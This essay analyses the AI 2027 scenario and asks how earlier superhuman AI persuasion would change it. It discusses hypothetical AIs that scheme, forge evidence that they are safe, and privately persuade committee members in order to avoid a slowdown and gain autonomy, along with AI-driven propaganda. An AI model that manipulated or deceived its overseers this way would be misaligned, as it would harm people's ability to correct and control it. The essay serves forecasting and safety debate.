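Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. Much of what Mercier describes is a defence against bad reasons, so it may offer less protection against a machine that gives mostly good reasons and leaves out those that would hurt its case.

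Even when people put up little resistance, the measured effects are a long way from the fourth bar. Of the people who opposed a policy at the start, just over half still didn't support it after talking to an AI, although they had nothing to lose by changing their minds. The quiz, in which wrong answers cost people money, is the closest anyone has come to testing OpenAI's Critical level. Claude's lies raised the share of wrong answers from about 30 per cent to 45 per cent, but those people thought they were answering correctly. Persuading someone to do what they know will harm them is much harder, and researchers can't ethically test it with serious stakes.

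## Would the story change if superhuman persuasion came earlier?

AIs already out-argue skilled people in short text conversations, so some kinds of superhuman persuasion may arrive earlier than they do in AI 2027. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, doesn't think the plot depends on the skill. It says the story would make sense even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics and lobbying as "a typical corporate lobbyist". If anything, it thinks the story underestimates superhuman persuasion, because the plot hardly uses it. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander says persuasion speeds things up, since AIs can use it before they have automated anything. But he calls the scenario "overdetermined", meaning that other causes would produce much the same outcome without persuasion.

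If Agent-5 were only as persuasive as an ordinary lobbyist, it would lose less influence than it might seem. It would still have its speed, its good advice and 400,000 copies that share a memory, and Washington has never dealt with that many lobbyists who share everything they know.

### Four decisions

We can test the claim on the decisions that matter most in the race ending.

| Decision | Who does the persuading | Most advanced AI | Would a typical lobbyist's skill do? |
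|---|---|---|---|
| October 2027: the Oversight Committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | Executives and the less worried researchers | Agent-4 | Yes, since no AI argues the case |
| November 2027: OpenBrain gives Agent-5 more autonomy | Agent-5 | Agent-5 | Probably, with forged evidence |
| November 2027: the President refuses a pause treaty | OpenBrain's leaders | Agent-5 | Yes |
| 2028: the military deploys Agent-5 widely | Agent-5 | Agent-5, by now far more capable | Probably, with the weapons it offers |

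People do all the arguing before the October vote. The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the project depends on an AI that may be misaligned. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is only two months behind. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise that adds safety training and monitoring but lets OpenBrain continue at almost full speed. This takes skill at office politics, but no more than many human executives have.

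Rejecting the treaty takes even less persuasion. China's leader offers unprecedented concessions, partly because his own safety experts have frightened him, and most Americans want their government to negotiate. But when OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", he nods. Agent-5 may have encouraged them behind the scenes, but American diplomats had already dismissed Chinese approaches in August, when OpenBrain was still working on Agent-4.

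Agent-5 needs more than lobbying skill to gain autonomy, because it has to forge convincing evidence that it is safe, and that takes superhuman research ability. It is then fairly easy to present the evidence to a committee that already wants to believe it.

The military also has strong practical reasons to want Agent-5. According to a footnote by the AI Futures Project, every wargame and simulation shows that Agent-5 is by far the best strategist America has. It also offers undersea drones that could follow enemy nuclear submarines and attack them all at once. With these advantages to offer, Agent-5 wouldn't need to be very persuasive to win over a military that feared China's weapons.

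The slowdown ending offers a rough comparison, because OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and no scheming AI advises the American government. American and Chinese diplomats still fail to reach a deal in December 2027. The President still chooses to race in February, and by May the Pentagon has first claim on the new robots. This supports Alexander's view that the outcome is overdetermined, at least for the treaty and the military build-up. But the AI Futures Project wrote both endings, so the comparison is evidence only of how it expects governments to behave.

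### Two votes

The October vote is different, because it is 6–4 in both endings. If two people changed their minds, one result would become the other.

When a vote is that close, a little more persuasive skill can make a large difference. If Agent-4 could talk privately to the six members who favour slowing down, and had an independent 10 per cent chance of winning over each, it would win over at least two of them 11 per cent of the time. With a 30 per cent chance for each, it would do so 58 per cent of the time. These figures are invented, and real committee members influence one another, but Agent-4 could change the result with far less than the ability to convince anyone of anything.

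*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a forum post about AI takeover, makes a similar argument. It predicts that AI company leaders will be the first targets, and especially easy ones, because they got their jobs partly by expecting AI to go well and are biased towards things they helped create.

The claim about the typical lobbyist is therefore right about Agent-5, which arrives after the vote, but it doesn't cover what a more persuasive Agent-4 could have done before it.

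### If Agent-1 could out-persuade anyone

AI 2027 doesn't explore what would happen if superhuman persuasion came earlier, so what follows is analysis. Suppose first that Agent-1 were more persuasive than any individual human but otherwise unchanged. OpenBrain releases Agent-1 to the public in early 2026, and the other leading companies are three to nine months behind, so several firms would soon be selling superhuman persuasion.

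Agent-1 is bad at even simple long tasks, so even with superhuman persuasion it would need a human to plan a campaign. It also wouldn't be pursuing a scheme of its own, since the AI Futures Project describes Agent-2 as still mostly aligned and Agent-4 as the first model to scheme against its makers. People would therefore choose what Agent-1 argued for, apart from any accidental influence of the kind that worries Altman.

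In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander writes that if one group controls a superpersuasive AI, it gets unprecedented political power. If nobody controls it, he imagines something like today's internet "on steroids", with sinister influencers gathering followers who believe whatever they are told. Early persuasion would probably look more like the second case. AI 2027 doesn't mention the November 2026 midterm elections, but both parties could use Agent-1 in them, and some of their efforts would cancel out. Fundraisers and fraudsters would gain more, because their targets usually hear from only one side.

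Politics around AI would change too. In the story, Chinese and Russian propaganda bots have spent years trying to turn Americans against AI, and they add to the backlash in October 2027. More persuasive bots could bring that backlash forward by a year. OpenBrain could also use Agent-1 to defend itself, so it is hard to say which side would benefit more.

The government would probably step in earlier. Alexander expects hacking to be the ability that first forces governments to confront hard security questions about AI, so some regulation may already exist by the time AIs can design bioweapons. If persuasion came first, it could have the same effect. Officials would have to decide in 2026 who may use a dangerous AI ability, before Agent-2's hacking gets their attention in February 2027.

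Early persuasion would also remove one reason people trust Agent-5. In December 2027, the public ignores warnings that Agent-5 is gathering power because earlier warnings about bioweapons, stock market crashes and "massive disinformation" came to nothing. If AIs had flooded the country with effective propaganda in 2026, the disinformation warning would have been right, and people might have listened to the warnings about Agent-5.

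### If it were Agent-3-mini

If superhuman persuasion arrived in July 2027 with Agent-3-mini, OpenBrain would have a strong reason to use it on the public, since 25 per cent of Americans approve of the company and 60 per cent disapprove. Approval would equal disapproval if 17.5 per cent of Americans, or about three in ten of those who disapprove, switched to approving.

In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48 per cent of people who opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI. At that rate, OpenBrain would have as many supporters as critics if about six in ten of its current critics had one such conversation. This estimate is optimistic, because critics would have good reason to distrust an AI that praised its own maker. The effect would also fade, but OpenBrain would only need it to last until the October vote, three months after the release.

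OpenBrain would probably be willing to try, judging by its secret instructions to the public version of Safer-4 in the slowdown ending. A persuasive Agent-3-mini would let it do the same ten months earlier. This could affect the committee's vote, because the AI Futures Project attributes the decision to slow down to both "immense public pressure" and the members' own fear of misalignment.

OpenBrain's critics could use Agent-3-mini too, unless the company stopped them. Rival AI companies are already pushing for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but in July their own models only approach what OpenBrain had in January. They would have to campaign with less persuasive models or rent OpenBrain's. So the effect on public opinion would depend heavily on whether OpenBrain gave everyone the same access.

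Outside testers examine Agent-3-mini a week before its release and find that it could help amateurs design a bioweapon. If they had also found that it was a superhuman persuader, officials would have had five months to prepare before Agent-5 began talking to Congress and the Cabinet. To stop people from seizing power, the AI Futures Project proposes three precautions for using superintelligent political advisers: transparent rules for how the AI chooses its advice, access for broad groups rather than one faction, and monitoring by many people with their own AIs. These precautions would also make it harder for an AI to manipulate one official in private.

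### What Agent-4 would inherit

The largest change would be that Agent-4, the first AI that schemes against OpenBrain, would probably be a superhuman persuader in September 2027, before the vote. Agent-4 starts out as a copy of Agent-3, which would presumably be at least as persuasive as Agent-3-mini, its smaller, cheaper version. In the original story, that advantage goes to Agent-5 in November.

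Even with superhuman persuasion, Agent-4 would still make some of the same mistakes. Its isolated copies would still contradict one another when OpenBrain's researchers question them. But the researchers do this only after the committee votes to slow down. A more persuasive Agent-4 might talk the committee out of slowing down, or reassure the researchers before they write the memo that leaks to the press.

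An earlier date for persuasion would warn people before a scheming AI exists, but it would also give that AI a skill it would otherwise lack. Which effect is stronger depends on how long the warning is. If the ability came with Agent-1, people would have more than a year and a half to get used to it before Agent-4 appeared. If it came with Agent-3-mini in July 2027, they would have two months, so that date looks much more dangerous. The quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues gives some support for the value of practice, because people grew less willing to follow an AI after catching it giving bad advice.

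Much of the story would stay the same if superhuman persuasion came earlier. Persuasion doesn't help OpenBrain find the better algorithms that produce the superhuman coder, and Agent-4 would still acquire the wrong goals, because those come from its training. China would probably still steal Agent-2. The AI Futures Project imagines the thieves using an employee's login, and a persuasive AI might help them recruit an employee, but in the scenario China has already had spies inside the company for years.

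### Kokotajlo's earlier order

Before AI 2027, Kokotajlo asked in *Persuasion Tools* (2020) whether AI could cause a disaster through persuasion without being generally intelligent or having aims of its own. He thought that progress would probably be gradual and slow and that defences would improve too, leaving society somewhat worse at working out what is true, but not insane.

In Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021), by 2024 companies and campaigns are already training large models to persuade people. Some campaigns use polls to find which content moves people towards a chosen opinion, then train their models to produce more of it. Chatbots are trained partly by rewarding them for convincing users to hold "better views". By 2026, propaganda has improved surprisingly fast and the internet has split into four territories, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist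 Party and Putin. Most people stay in one territory and adopt its opinions.

The AIs that do this in 2024 are poor at reasoning. On long tasks they lose track and often end up producing gibberish. Powerful persuasion therefore comes years before AI can automate research, which is close to the order Altman predicted in 2023. It also comes from deliberately training AIs with changes in people's opinions as the reward. In AI 2027, persuasion arrives late and as a by-product of general ability.

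The wave of propaganda didn't come, and Kokotajlo agreed in an interview for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) that he had "basically missed" on this. His usual explanation is that governments, companies and parties were slower to misuse the technology than he had feared, but he told Collier he was no longer sure. He also suggested that he had expected technology companies to keep favouring the left in their moderation, which would have driven the right to build its own platforms. Instead, many companies became more neutral or changed sides.

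He and Collier also said that changes of opinion are hard to measure quickly enough for reinforcement learning. Even so, Kokotajlo thinks AI propaganda could be as widespread as he predicted without anyone having noticed, or so rare that it hardly matters.

None of this explains why persuasion comes later in AI 2027. After ChatGPT came out, Kokotajlo commented under *What 2026 looks like* that he had become "a bit less concerned" about AI persuasion but was "not sure why". AI 2027's foreword says the 2021 story got many things wrong, but it doesn't discuss propaganda. Kokotajlo has also said the team cut many subplots from AI 2027, without saying whether propaganda was among them.

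He may not have changed his mind about the order. The 2021 story is about people using AI to influence the public, while AI 2027 is mainly about an AI influencing a few powerful people for its own ends. Someone could consistently expect the first in 2024 and the second in 2027.

### A ten-year delay

*AI 2040* (2026), the AI Futures Project's next scenario, is a recommendation rather than a forecast, so it can't be used to infer whether the team now expects superhuman persuasion earlier. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox describe a verified deal between the two countries to ban runaway intelligence explosions, followed by a cautious decade spent on alignment and on spreading the technology's power widely. Axios lists the main measures as slower research, more transparency from AI companies, and more countries and companies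 sharing power, none of which is specifically about persuasion.

If AI became a superhuman persuader when superintelligence was close, as in AI 2027, but governments then held superintelligence back, people could live with superhuman persuaders for years instead of a month. They would have time to learn when to distrust these persuaders, and they would have rival advisers to consult. Superhuman persuasion would then arrive well before superintelligence, as Altman predicted, but because governments had delayed superintelligence.
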